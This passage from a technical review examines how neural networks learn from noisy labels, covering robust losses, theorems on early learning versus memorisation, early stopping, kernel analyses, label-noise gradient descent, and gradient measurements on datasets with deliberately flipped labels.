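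Comparing losses on the same features is a fairer test. With DINOv2 features and the worst labels, a robust loss based on the sigmoid function reached 96.7%, one percentage point above cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100N, cross-entropy was slightly better than all four alternatives tested, which scored between 82.0% and 82.9%. Robust losses add little when a simple classifier is trained on good features.

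Keeping the features frozen mattered more. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues fitted a linear classifier on a smaller version of DINOv2, then trained the whole network. This second step raised accuracy from 96% to 98% on correct CIFAR-10 labels, but lowered it from 91% to 67% on the worst labels.

To estimate relative signal strength on the worst labels, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues trained one linear classifier on correct labels and one on noisy labels, and used their predictions in place of the posteriors η and η̃. By this estimate, the signal is absent for at most 4% of the pictures, although 40% of the labels are wrong. The noise lowered accuracy by a similar amount, 3.5 points from the 99.3% that the same features gave with correct labels. The estimate depends on how well the two linear classifiers approximate the posteriors, and the researchers present it as a conjecture.

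They also corrupted CIFAR-10 with simulated part-dependent noise and trained the same classifier on DINOv2 features.

| Share of wrong labels | Symmetric noise | Part-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| 20% | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| 30% | 99.1 | 98.2 |
| 40% | 99.1 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 99.1 | 74.7 |

Symmetric and part-dependent noise have nearly the same effect up to a noise rate of 30%. At 50%, accuracy under symmetric noise has barely changed, because each wrong label is still only a ninth as common as the correct one. Under part-dependent noise, a quarter of the predictions are wrong, which is consistent with a wrong label becoming the most common one for more of the pictures.

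## How the effect of wrong labels develops during training

The expected gradient describes only the first pass through a finite training set. In later passes, a large network can memorise every label, right or wrong, but it tends to learn the correct ones first. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised. Early in training, the network assigned many of the wrongly labelled pictures to their true class, but later it assigned them to the class on their label.

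*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures memorisation by how strongly a model's predictions depend on the observed labels, given the true class. A model that has learned only the true classes scores zero, no matter how many of its training labels are wrong.

### Two clusters and a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier learns in this order. In their model, class 1 is centred on a vector v of length 1 and class 0 on −v. Each point is its class centre plus random noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. The best classifier depends only on which side of a plane the point is on, where the plane passes through the origin and is perpendicular to v. A share Δ of the labels is assigned by coin toss, so a share Δ/2 is wrong.

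With σ = 0.1 and d = 10,000, each point lies about σ√d = 10 units from the centre of its cloud, while the centres are only 2 units apart. The best classifier still makes almost no mistakes, because each example's noise has a different direction and very little of it lies along v.

As in the four-point example, the classifier uses a weight vector, here θ, to compute a score θ·x and from it the probability p of class 1. A descent step adds to θ a small multiple of the average of (ỹ − p)x over the n training examples. At the start θ is random and has almost no component along v, so every p is close to ½ and every coefficient ỹ − p is close to ½ or −½. An example with a correct label pushes θ along v by ½. This is true for both classes, since an example of class 0 has a negative coefficient and a negative centre. An example with a wrong label pushes θ by −½. The average push along v is therefore

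½ (1 − Δ/2) − ½ (Δ/2) = ½ (1 − Δ).

With Δ = 0.4, 20% of the labels are wrong and the push is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for correct labels. The noise parts of the examples point in random directions and mostly cancel. Their average has length about ½σ√(d/n), which is less than 0.05 if there are more examples than dimensions. The first step is then within 10° of v.

Suppose θ has grown along v until the model gives the typical example a probability of 0.8 for its true class. The coefficient of a correctly labelled example has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.2, and that of a wrongly labelled example has grown from 0.5 to 0.8. The pushes along v now cancel, since 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8. The remaining gradient lies mostly in the noise directions of the individual examples, where each wrongly labelled example contributes four times as strongly as each correctly labelled one.

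Memorisation happens in those directions. In the example with d = 10,000, adding a small multiple c of one example's noise to θ changes that example's score by about σ²d · c = 100c, but changes any other example's score by only about σ²√d · c = c, up or down at random. The classifier can therefore move one wrongly labelled point to the side that matches its label and leave most other points roughly where they were.

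The theorem holds as n and d grow large together, for σ below a constant that depends on Δ and for a ratio d/n between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. The full proof also assumes a random starting point, a fixed step size η below 1 and, for convenience, Δ of at most ½. With probability approaching 1, there is then a step T, at least of order 1/η, with the following properties:

- Until T, the component of each descent step along v is at least a sixth of the step's length.
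- Between the start and T, the accuracy on wrongly labelled examples, judged by their true labels, rises from about 50% to over 99.99%.
- Over the same period, the average squared coefficient falls by at least about 5% for examples with correct labels and rises by at least about 5% for the others.
- If training continues forever, the classifier memorises every observed label.

The lower limit on d/n makes it almost certain that some linear classifier reproduces every observed label. The proof counts the labellings of n points that no linear classifier can reproduce. There are at most about twice as many of these as there are labellings with n − d errors or fewer. In the worst case, they would be the labellings with the fewest errors, which are the most probable. About Δn/2 of the labels are wrong, so if n − d is smaller than that, the observed labelling almost certainly has too many errors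 to be one of them. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then eventually finds a classifier that reproduces it. With Δ = 0.4, the condition is d > 0.8n.

The theorem covers only the beginning and end of training. T is the step at which the component of θ along v reaches 0.1, when the coefficients have barely started to separate. The theorem also does not cover accuracy on new points after memorisation, so it does not show that memorisation is harmful.

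### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues used this analysis to design a loss that preserves what the model learns early. For each training example they keep a target t, a running average of the model's own past probabilities for that example. Their loss is the cross-entropy plus λ log(1 − p·t), where p·t = Σ_k p_k t_k is large when the current prediction agrees with the target. The gradient becomes

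∇z(x) (p − ỹ + λg), with g_k = p_k (p·t − t_k)/(1 − p·t).

For the class that dominates the target, t_k is larger than the average p·t, so g_k is negative and the extra term raises that class's score. The table shows the slope for the cat score on a picture of a cat, with three classes and λ = 2. In the first row, p is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and t is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), and in the second, both are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

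| Stage | Label "cat", cross-entropy | Label "cat", regularised | Label "dog", cross-entropy | Label "dog", regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.30 | −1.01 | +0.70 | −0.01 |
| Late | −0.02 | −0.99 | +0.98 | +0.01 |

With cross-entropy alone, correct labels lose influence as the model becomes confident, and wrong labels gain it. The extra term keeps the influence of correct labels strong and almost cancels that of wrong ones. The logarithm is essential because it divides the extra term's gradient by 1 − p·t, which shrinks as the model grows confident and so keeps the gradient from fading.

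With ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy from 82% to 89% when 40% of the labels were redrawn at random, and from 54% to 74% when 80% were. With 40% asymmetric noise, accuracy rose from 80% to 90%. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, where accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.9%. That dataset has a million pictures from shopping websites with labels taken from the surrounding text, and about 38% of the labels are wrong.

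The regularisation relies on early predictions being right. If the model puts a cat in the wrong class early on, the target stores that mistake, and the extra term then counteracts a correct label just as it would a wrong one.

### Signal and background in a convolutional network

In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed a network that learns its own features. Each input has two patches. The signal patch is a fixed vector μ for one class and −μ for the other. The background patch is random noise unrelated to the class. The network applies one layer of trainable filters to both patches and has a fixed output layer. Each label flips with probability a or b, depending on the class, with both rates below one half.

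Gradient descent changes the filters only by adding multiples of μ and of the training backgrounds. Han and colleagues therefore track one signal coefficient per filter, which measures how much of μ training has added to the filter, and one background coefficient per filter and training example. If an example's label is correct, the network's score for that label is roughly the average signal coefficient plus the example's average background coefficient. If the label is wrong, the score is roughly the average background coefficient minus the average signal coefficient. The network memorises the wrong label once the first exceeds the second.

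The signal coefficient and the background coefficients grow at different speeds. Every training example changes the signal coefficient, with correct labels raising it and wrong labels lowering it, while only one example changes each background coefficient. The relative speed depends on n‖μ‖²/(σ²d), where n is the number of examples, ‖μ‖² is the squared length of the signal and σ²d is the squared length of a typical background. The theory requires this ratio to stay of constant order as the problem grows. It also requires small initial weights and a dimension d of at least the order of n².

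In stage one, all examples have similar coefficients in the gradient, and the signal grows faster than the background. By the end of this stage, the network classifies every training example by its true class, including the wrongly labelled ones. In stage two, the correctly labelled examples have little loss, while the wrongly labelled ones still have a large loss. The background coefficients of the wrongly labelled examples keep growing, and the gradient updates from these examples can make the signal coefficient fall for a time. By the time the training loss is close to zero, the network has memorised a fixed share of the wrong labels.

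This supports early stopping. At the end of stage one, the error on new inputs is at most exp(−d/(Cn)) for some constant C, which is tiny when d is of order n². The loss at that point is also below log 2 for every correctly labelled example and above log 2 for every mislabelled one, which supports the common practice of discarding examples with a high loss.

The theory does not give the stopping time for a real network, and Han and colleagues suggest stopping where validation accuracy peaks. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2024) use no held-out examples. They count how many training pictures change predicted class from one epoch, or pass through the data, to the next, and stop at the first minimum of a smoothed version of that count. When they trained ResNet-18, this minimum occurred close to the point of lowest test error. Test error then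 rose as the network fitted the mislabelled pictures. Predictions on correctly labelled pictures also became unstable, and more than half of these pictures were no longer consistently classified correctly over eight epochs.

Han and colleagues also prove that late training does harm. Once the training loss is near zero, the test error is at least half the smaller flip rate, so at least 10% if a = b = 0.2. But this result depends on an unusual test set, in which each input contains the background of a randomly chosen training example plus fresh noise, to imitate misleading features that recur in real data. If the network has memorised a background together with a wrong label, it can misclassify test inputs with the same background. The same argument would not apply to an entirely new background, because it would be almost perpendicular to every memorised one.

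Han and colleagues also trained a VGG network, a deeper convolutional design, on the aeroplanes and automobiles of CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the mislabelled pictures, measured against their wrong labels, fell at first and then climbed to 100%, as the theory predicts. Test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on unflipped labels. This gap measures the total harm from the wrong labels. Measuring the harm from memorising them would require a comparison with the same network earlier in training.

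### Deep networks that did not get worse

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) made the second comparison in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* Their training set had 2,800 images of cats, 2,800 of dogs and 1,400 of automobiles from CIFAR-10. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, and gave each automobile a fixed label, cat or dog, by coin toss. They tracked the error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and the share of automobiles that the network had not yet assigned to their random label.

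The experiments used convolutional networks with two, four and six layers and two deeper residual networks, trained for 1,500 epochs with about 1, 10 or 100 parameters per training picture. They also included a model with fixed random features and a trainable output layer. The fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks showed the familiar pattern of test error rising as they fitted the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every automobile, and it hardly rose afterwards.

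Boncoraglio and Zdeborová varied the set-up to see whether this depended on the details:

- With cross-entropy, randomly shifted and mirrored pictures and a decaying learning rate, five architectures with about 2.7 million parameters each reached a stable test error close to their best. Most of them trained for 2,000 epochs.
- The large deep networks kept a small gap between their best and final test errors across several optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes.
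- A residual network showed the same plateau with training sets of 1,536 to 9,216 pictures, and with random labels on up to 80% of them.
- Random labels on 1,400 cats and dogs instead of automobiles gave a similar result. With the square loss, some architectures had a visible rise in test error after their best point, but it was smaller than in the shallow models.

The automobile experiment isolates memorisation, but it resembles open-set noise more than ordinary mislabelling. An automobile has no correct label in a cat-or-dog task, and the test set contains no automobiles whose predictions a memorised label could affect. The cat-and-dog version is closer to the noise models in the earlier sections. It randomises 20% of the labels, so only about 10% are wrong.

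The random labels may still have done harm even without a late rise. The plateau level varied a great deal between conditions, and a larger share of random labels leaves fewer pictures to learn from. The experiments compare each network with its own earlier performance and show that stopping earlier would not have helped.

### A kernel that fits every label

Benign overfitting means fitting every noisy label while still predicting new inputs well. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all such results for neural networks require far more dimensions than examples. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, shows that adding a constant term to a linear classifier can make the conditions for benign overfitting stricter, especially when labels are noisy. But an overfitted model can predict well and still be worse than it was earlier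 in training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová looked for a model that predicts best at the end of training and found one among kernel methods.

A kernel k(x, x′) is a fixed measure of the similarity between two inputs. The model's prediction for a new input x is Σ_i c_i k(x_i, x), a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, and training adjusts only the weights c_i. Very wide networks behave like kernel models when their internal features barely change during training. In the analysis, the inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions, and the true class depends on which side of a random plane a point lies. A share Δ of the labels are random, with both classes equally likely. Training minimises the square loss in infinitely small steps until the model fits every label exactly. The analysis lets the numbers of examples and dimensions grow large in a fixed ratio.

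In this limit the similarities between training examples simplify to

K = μ₁² C + μ⋆² I,

apart from a constant that doesn't affect the errors. C contains the inner products x_i·x_j/d, and I is the identity matrix. The linear part, with strength μ₁², picks up any trend that runs across the inputs, so it determines the predictions on new inputs. The other part, with strength μ⋆², links each training example only to itself. It can absorb the error in one label without affecting predictions elsewhere.

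A single parameter, the kernel angle γ, describes the balance: tan γ = μ₁/μ⋆. Whether training should stop early depends only on how γ compares with a critical angle,

sin² γ_c = (2/π)(1 − Δ)².

The right-hand side is the share of the variation in the labels that a linear function of the input can explain. Even with no random labels it is only 2/π, or about 64%, because a linear function cannot reproduce labels that jump from one value to another. The left-hand side is the linear part's share of the kernel's total strength, which is μ₁²/(μ₁² + μ⋆²) for any kernel. The two shares are equal at the critical angle.

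| Random labels (Δ) | Wrong labels | Critical angle | Linear share of the kernel at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45.9° | 52% |
| 20% | 10% | 39.7° | 41% |
| 50% | 25% | 23.5° | 16% |
| 80% | 40% | 9.2° | 3% |

If γ is above the critical angle, the test error falls to a minimum and then rises, so early stopping helps. If γ is below it, the test error falls throughout training, but the final model is worse than the one at the critical angle. At exactly the critical angle, the fully trained model has the lowest test error that any kernel in the family reaches at any time. The critical angle does not depend on the number of examples per dimension or on the size of the initial weights.

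On new inputs, the fully trained kernel model gives the same predictions as a linear fit with an ℓ2 penalty of strength μ⋆²/μ₁². This explains the boundary. The more random the labels, the stronger the penalty should be. Early stopping acts like an additional penalty, so it helps only kernels whose built-in penalty is too weak. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová show that adding an explicit penalty of the right size to such a kernel lowers its error to that of the critical kernel, which early stopping never quite achieves.

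Training too long sometimes does little harm. For a kernel with an angle of 36°, early stopping helps once more than 26% of the labels are random, but the gain is only a few tenths of a percentage point. Even the best kernel doesn't remove the effect of label noise. With 1.5 examples per dimension, the calculated lowest possible test error is 24.6% when 10% of the labels are random, compared with 21.5% as that share approaches zero.

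The kernel model shows that fitting random labels need not raise the test error, but it does not explain why the deep networks behaved this way. Its similarity measure is fixed, while a network's features change throughout training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not show that their networks come close to the critical balance, and they leave open how depth, size and training would produce it. In a further test on CIFAR-10 images, the width of the kernel determined whether the test error rose at the end. Kernels without a late rise still differed a lot in their final error, so the absence of a rise is weak evidence of good performance.

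### Labels redrawn at every step

The wrong labels discussed so far stay wrong throughout training, but some methods deliberately flip labels and draw new flips at every step. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* that this can improve generalisation. They use the same two patches, signal and background, but the original labels are correct and the signal is weak. The ratio n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) is small, so the background coefficients grow first. Ordinary gradient descent fits the training set by memorising backgrounds, and its test error stays at 24% or more.

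If each label flips with a small probability at each step, the network cannot keep fitting the background of any one example. Suppose the flip probability is 0.1 and the network already gives an example's label a probability of 0.99. A step with the original label raises the score in proportion to 0.01, and a step with a flipped label lowers it in proportion to 0.99. The average change is proportional to 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.99 = −0.09, so the example's background coefficient shrinks until its probability is back near 0.9. Huang and colleagues prove that the background coefficients fluctuate around a constant level, while the signal coefficient, to which all examples contribute, keeps growing until it determines the predictions. The training loss never approaches zero, but the test error falls to at most 2 exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C.

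An example with a fixed wrong label carries that label in every pass, so each step pushes its score in the same direction until the network fits the label. If labels are flipped at random anew in each pass, the same example also appears with the opposite label, and the expected gradient describes the whole of training instead of just the first pass. On average, these fresh flips have the same effect as label smoothing, although Huang and colleagues point out that the randomness of the flips can still make training proceed differently.

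This randomness matters even when the model already fits every label. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) considers training that adds fresh random noise to the target at each step. For the square loss, if the model's output f(x) equals the label and the noise is ζ, the gradient is −ζ∇f(x). These gradients average to zero, but they are larger where the output is more sensitive to the parameters. When many models fit the data equally well, the random updates slowly move the parameters towards models whose outputs are less sensitive. According to *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), several earlier analyses found that label noise leads to flatter minima in this way, and some found that this helps generalisation. In contrast, once a network has memorised fixed wrong labels, its gradient fades and the random updates stop.

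Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, found that fresh label noise moves a network with two linear layers from the lazy regime to the rich regime. In the lazy regime, the weights stay close to their initial values and the features hardly change, while in the rich regime the network learns new features.

Huang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the original labels are correct and applies to a two-layer network with one activation function. It doesn't show whether fresh label flips would also protect a network against wrong labels already in its data. In their experiments, a VGG-16 network trained with fresh flips outperformed ordinary training on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, and its lead grew as they added more noise. The flips also slow training, since the network can take many more steps to learn the signal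 than ordinary training takes to fit its data.

### From solvable models to real networks

In both the models and the experiments, correct labels are learned before wrong ones. Correct labels share a pattern that many examples support, so the model learns it quickly, while each wrong label needs its own adjustment. ResNet-34, ResNet-18 and VGG all learned in this order, though they are much more complicated than a linear classifier or a two-layer network. Liu and colleagues also plotted the gradient coefficients of ResNet-34, which shrank for pictures with correct labels and stayed large for those with wrong ones, as in the theorem.

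The evidence is mixed on whether memorisation then makes predictions worse. The linear theorem does not cover this, the harm in the two-patch theory depends on test inputs that reuse training backgrounds, and either outcome is possible with the kernel. In real networks, Yuan and colleagues saw the test error of ResNet-18 rise, while Boncoraglio and Zdeborová saw almost no rise in theirs. Size alone does not explain the difference. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, four times as many as the networks in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's cross-entropy experiments. Their tasks had two classes, and when they put random labels on cats and dogs, only about a tenth of the labels were wrong. Many standard experiments use ten or a hundred classes with 20% to 80% of the labels wrong. Testing large, deep networks under those conditions, and comparing the best and final test error, would help to settle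 the question.

All of these models also assume that wrong labels are random. Han and colleagues list errors that depend on an example's content as a limitation of their theory. If annotators label most blurry cats "dog", the error is a pattern that many examples support, so the network learns it in the same early phase as the true classes. Stopping early does not remove the error, and early-learning regularisation stores "dog" in the targets for those cats and counteracts the few correct labels.

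## Measuring gradients in networks trained on planted errors

In the solvable models of the previous section, correct labels dominate the updates early in training, and wrong labels catch up once the network has learned the true classes. Experimenters can check whether real networks behave this way by planting the errors themselves. They start from a data set with reliable labels, change a chosen share of them at random and keep a list of the changes. They then train the network on the altered data set and use the list to track the clean and flipped examples separately.

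The researchers count how often the network gives the true label for flipped examples and how often it has memorised the planted one. They also sum the gradients within each group of examples and compare the two sums by length and by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

### Equal and opposite gradients

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) reports gradient measurements for ResNet-9, a small image classifier. The researchers changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels to a random wrong class and trained the network for 50 epochs in batches of 512. Between epochs 15 and 20, the gradient from the mislabelled examples was about as large as the gradient from the other 90% combined. For most of epochs 10 to 30, when they say the network learned the wrong labels, the two gradients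 had a cosine similarity below −0.75 in every layer. The gradients largely cancelled, so the total gradient was much smaller than either.

The factor p − ỹ in the gradient predicts both findings. Suppose the network assigns probability q to the true class of a typical picture and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. For a clean example, p − ỹ is q − 1 at the true class and (1 − q)/(K − 1) at each other class. For flipped examples, averaged over all possible wrong labels, it is q at the true class and −q/(K − 1) at each other class, which is the clean vector multiplied by −q/(1 − q). Because the flips are random, flipped pictures look like clean ones and have the same Jacobian on average, so the two average gradients point in opposite directions. The chain rule carries p − ỹ back through the whole network, so the gradients should oppose each other in every layer.

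The same formula gives the lengths. The clean total is proportional to 0.9 × (1 − q) and the flipped total to 0.1 × q. An untrained network with ten classes has q = 0.1, so its clean total is 81 times as large as its flipped total. At q = 0.9 the totals are equal, as Maini and colleagues measured. The pushes on the two-cluster classifier in the previous section cancelled for the same reason.

The vectors p − ỹ for a single clean picture and a single flipped one are less exactly opposed, because the wrong label also pushes up its own class. Their cosine is −0.71 at q = 0.9. Averaging over many different wrong labels removes most of that extra push, so the cosine between the group averages should be closer to −1.

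Maini and colleagues conclude from the opposed gradients that memorising wrong labels may not be harmless. The calculation weakens that inference, because it gives equal and opposite gradients for a network that predicts as well as the observed labels allow and has memorised nothing. The opposition alone therefore doesn't show that memorisation damages predictions on new pictures. Maini and colleagues also note that gradients opposed across a layer need not be opposed at each neuron. When they removed neurons one at a time until a prediction changed, they found that a memorised label often depended on only about five neurons, scattered over several layers.

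### What remains when the shared pushes cancel

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) explains the order of learning by how well the gradients of different examples agree, which it calls coherence. As in the solvable models, updates are larger in directions that many examples share than in directions specific to one example. In the paper's smallest illustration, four training examples share one feature and each also has a feature of its own. The average gradient is four times as large for the shared feature, so the model relies mostly on it.

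Their measure of coherence estimates how many examples in a sample benefit from a step taken for one of them. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs, it rose to about 40 in a sample of 50,000. When they replaced the photographs with random pixels, it usually stayed below 5. They then gave half of the ImageNet pictures random labels and found higher coherence among the correctly labelled pictures, which the network also learned much faster. The measure is an average over the whole network, so it can hide differences between layers. In AlexNet, an older design, coherence on random pixels also reached 40, though on real photographs it peaked at more than twice that. In the first layer, however, the gradients of different random pictures were nearly perpendicular.

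Chatterjee and Zielinski add that the gradients of wrong labels are too weak to interfere with those of correct ones, which seems to contradict the equal lengths in ResNet-9. The formula for p − ỹ suggests that each description holds at a different time. Early in training, the gradients of wrong labels have little in common. Once the network is confident, every cat image with a flipped label pushes the cat score down, so the gradients of flipped examples agree with one another and oppose the clean ones. In a footnote, Chatterjee and Zielinski allow for some such agreement and link it to the drop in test accuracy late in training.

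When the shared pushes cancel, the remaining gradient should consist of directions specific to individual examples. Bathula and Joshi (2026) measured this spread in *Fisher Rank Inflation*. For each training picture, they computed the last-layer gradient, which is p − ỹ multiplied by the picture's features. They then computed the effective rank of all these gradients, which counts the directions in which they vary and gives weak directions less weight. If the variation is split evenly among three directions, the effective rank is 3.

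Bathula and Joshi trained ResNet-18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The effective rank rose as the network began to fit the planted labels and fell again after memorisation. It peaked at 29 without planted errors, 63 with 20% of the labels wrong and 97 with 60% wrong. They also removed examples one at a time to see which raised the rank most. With half of the labels wrong, 95 of the top 100 were examples with flipped labels. The count was 69 for a vision transformer, where the effect was weaker and one of their theoretical conditions for it did not hold.

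### Which labels a network fits first

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* timed the two phases in a multilayer perceptron, a simple network of fully connected layers, with two hidden layers of 512 units. The network was trained on the MNIST digits in batches of 256 with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. The table shows averages over ten runs at each rate of symmetric noise.

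| Wrong labels | Flipped examples given their true label at epoch 5 | Epoch at which 10% of wrong labels are memorised | Epoch at which half are memorised | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 11 | 18 | 97% | 86% |
| 40% | 96% | 12 | 20 | 97% | 66% |
| 60% | 94% | 12 | 21 | 95% | 43% |
| 80% | 83% | 10 | 23 | 86% | 20% |

Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorisation began, and then fell to near the share of correct labels in the training set. This perceptron therefore needed early stopping, unlike the large, deep networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová.

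The same experiments tested the expected-gradient formula beyond its usual range. With ten classes and every label wrong, the factor s is 1 − 10/9 = −0.11, so the clean part of the gradient should reverse and the network should learn to avoid the true class. Its test accuracy was 0.5%, compared with 10% for random guessing. When every label was redrawn from all ten classes, s was zero and test accuracy was 10.1%.

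Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order. Their task was modular arithmetic, mainly addition modulo 113, in which the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained a network with one hidden layer on half of all pairs, with a share of the answers replaced by random wrong ones. Each update used the whole training set. Accuracy on the wrong answers rose before accuracy on the correct ones, and the gap was wider when fewer answers were wrong. This happened with Adam, two other adaptive optimisers and plain gradient descent.

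To explain it, Liu and Lu add up the gradients of the N_c correct and the N_n wrong examples, giving G_c and G_n. A small step along the total gradient lowers the average loss per example in proportion to

G_c · (G_c + G_n) / N_c for correct labels and G_n · (G_c + G_n) / N_n for wrong labels.

They found that G_c · G_n was negative at the start of training, but both groups still improved. They argue that the smaller group can gain more per example, and that full-batch training repeats the same push at every step. Small batches each contain different wrong labels, so a direction that helps memorise one batch's wrong labels does little for the next batch's.

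Group size alone cannot explain faster improvement on wrong labels. The negative product G_c · G_n reduces the improvement of both groups, and the reduction per example is larger for wrong labels because it is divided by the smaller number N_n. Wrong labels can improve faster only if their own gradients add up better, meaning that the squared length of G_n per wrong example exceeds the squared length of G_c per correct one.

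The structure of addition modulo 113 may explain this. Each row of the addition table contains every answer once, so two correct examples with the same first number never share an answer, and training on one lowers the scores of the others' answers. Random wrong answers sometimes coincide, and training on one of those examples also improves the others. A simplified model gives each first number and each second number its own score for every answer, and starts from uniform guessing. With half of the table in the training set and 30% wrong answers, its first step improves a correct example about 0.65 times as much as a wrong one. The ratio is 0.55 with 10% wrong answers and 0.9 with 80%, which agrees with the wider gap that Liu and Lu saw at low noise. The calculation covers one step of a much simpler model, so it is only a candidate explanation.

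Liu and Lu also report the reversed order on MNIST. With 5% of the labels flipped, a three-layer network trained on the full batch matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after the first epoch. Chance explains these figures without any memorisation. A network that gives the true class 2.9% of the time gives one of the nine other classes 97.1% of the time, so it matches a random wrong label in 97.1/9 = 10.8% of cases. With 20% of labels flipped, the same calculation predicts 10.8%, and the measured figure was 10.75%. By the second epoch, accuracy was 46% on correct labels and 6% on wrong ones. Chance cannot explain the arithmetic result, because a random guess there is right less than 1% of the time and the network went on to fit all the wrong answers.

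The perceptron learned the true classes first and the arithmetic network fitted the wrong answers first, but the two experiments differ in several ways. The choice of optimiser does not seem to explain the opposite orders, because the perceptron kept its order with plain gradient descent and momentum, and the arithmetic network kept its order with every optimiser tried. Five epochs are about 1,200 updates for the perceptron but only five in full-batch training. Batch size may contribute, but full batches do not reverse the order by themselves. The theorem of Liu and colleagues on two clusters assumes full-batch gradient descent, and the model still fits the correct labels first. When steps are small, the batches of one epoch also add up to nearly the same movement as one full-batch step.

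The task is the most likely cause of the reversal. Pictures of the same digit look alike, so correct labels share a direction that an untrained network can already use. Sums modulo 113 have no such similarity, so the network has to fit the correct answers one by one, and it usually finds the rule long after it has fitted the training set. Training the arithmetic network with small batches would show how much of the reversal depends on batch size.

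The network found the rule even when 80% of the answers were wrong. This agrees with the formulas for symmetric noise, since each of the 112 wrong answers to a sum has a probability of only 0.7%, against 20% for the correct one. But the network's output hid the rule because the network also had to reproduce the wrong answers. Networks that have learned modular addition store it as waves, with each hidden unit's weights rising and falling regularly over the numbers 0 to 112. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit. The reduced network was nearly perfect on new sums, while the discarded part retained much of the memory for wrong answers. Keeping or dropping whole units, without using the wave structure, helped much less, so the method works only if the experimenter already knows what form the rule takes.

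The order in which a network fits correct and wrong labels matters for methods that use its early predictions to decide which labels to believe. *LiNC* (2026) gives each example a trust value, which rises when the loss on the observed label is below the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and falls otherwise. If the model gives cat, dog and car probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80. An example labelled "cat" has a loss of 0.36, so its trust value rises, while one labelled "dog" has a loss of 1.61, so its trust value falls. If the network had fitted the wrong labels first, the same rule would raise the trust values of wrongly labelled examples.

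### Changing the gradient to test the mechanism

Chatterjee and Zielinski tested whether weak private directions cause memorisation by removing them, because measurements alone can't establish the cause. For each parameter, they sorted the gradients of the 100 examples in a batch and clipped the largest and smallest values, so that no single example could move the parameter far. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST with random labels on 25% to 100% of the digits. Clipping the eight most extreme values at each end stopped the network from memorising, and its training accuracy stayed below what it would have reached by learning only the correct labels. Clipping slowed the learning of correct labels much less than it slowed memorisation, though strong clipping sometimes made training unstable, and accuracy then fell.

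Before each update, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. It aims to reach flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, studied a version that makes this move separately for each example. On CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, its best test accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than that of ordinary training. Accuracy peaked in the middle of training, long before the loss converged, so the flatness of the final solution can't explain the gain.

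Baek and colleagues separate two possible sources of the effect of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), p − ỹ and the Jacobian. In a linear classifier the Jacobian is the input itself, so only p − ỹ can change. SAM's weight perturbation lowers the score in favour of the observed label by a constant. If that constant is 1, the gradient is multiplied by 2.5 for an example the classifier fits with a score of 3, but by only 1.03 for an example it gets wrong with a score of −3. Because the classifier fits correct labels first, they keep their influence for longer. Early-learning regularisation has much the same effect.

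Deep networks also showed this reweighting, but it accounted for little of the gain. When Baek and colleagues applied the move only to p − ỹ in ResNet-18, accuracy barely improved, whereas applying it only to the Jacobian kept almost all of the improvement. For a network with two linear layers, they showed that the Jacobian part acts approximately like a penalty on the size of the last layer's weights and inputs. Adding such a penalty to ordinary training of deep networks recovered much, but not all, of the gain. They suggest that smaller outputs keep the network from becoming very confident, so correct examples never stop contributing to the gradient.

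Mai (2026), in *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics*, also limits the growth of the weights. OrthoGrad removes the part of each gradient parallel to the current weights, so an update mostly turns the weights without lengthening them. In a small convolutional network trained on 500 MNIST digits with 30% wrong labels, OrthoGrad raised test accuracy from 52% to 69% and lowered training accuracy from 97% to 71%, close to the 70% of labels that were correct. With 48,000 digits, the gradients were already nearly perpendicular to the weights, so there was little to remove. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the network eventually memorised the wrong labels with or without OrthoGrad.

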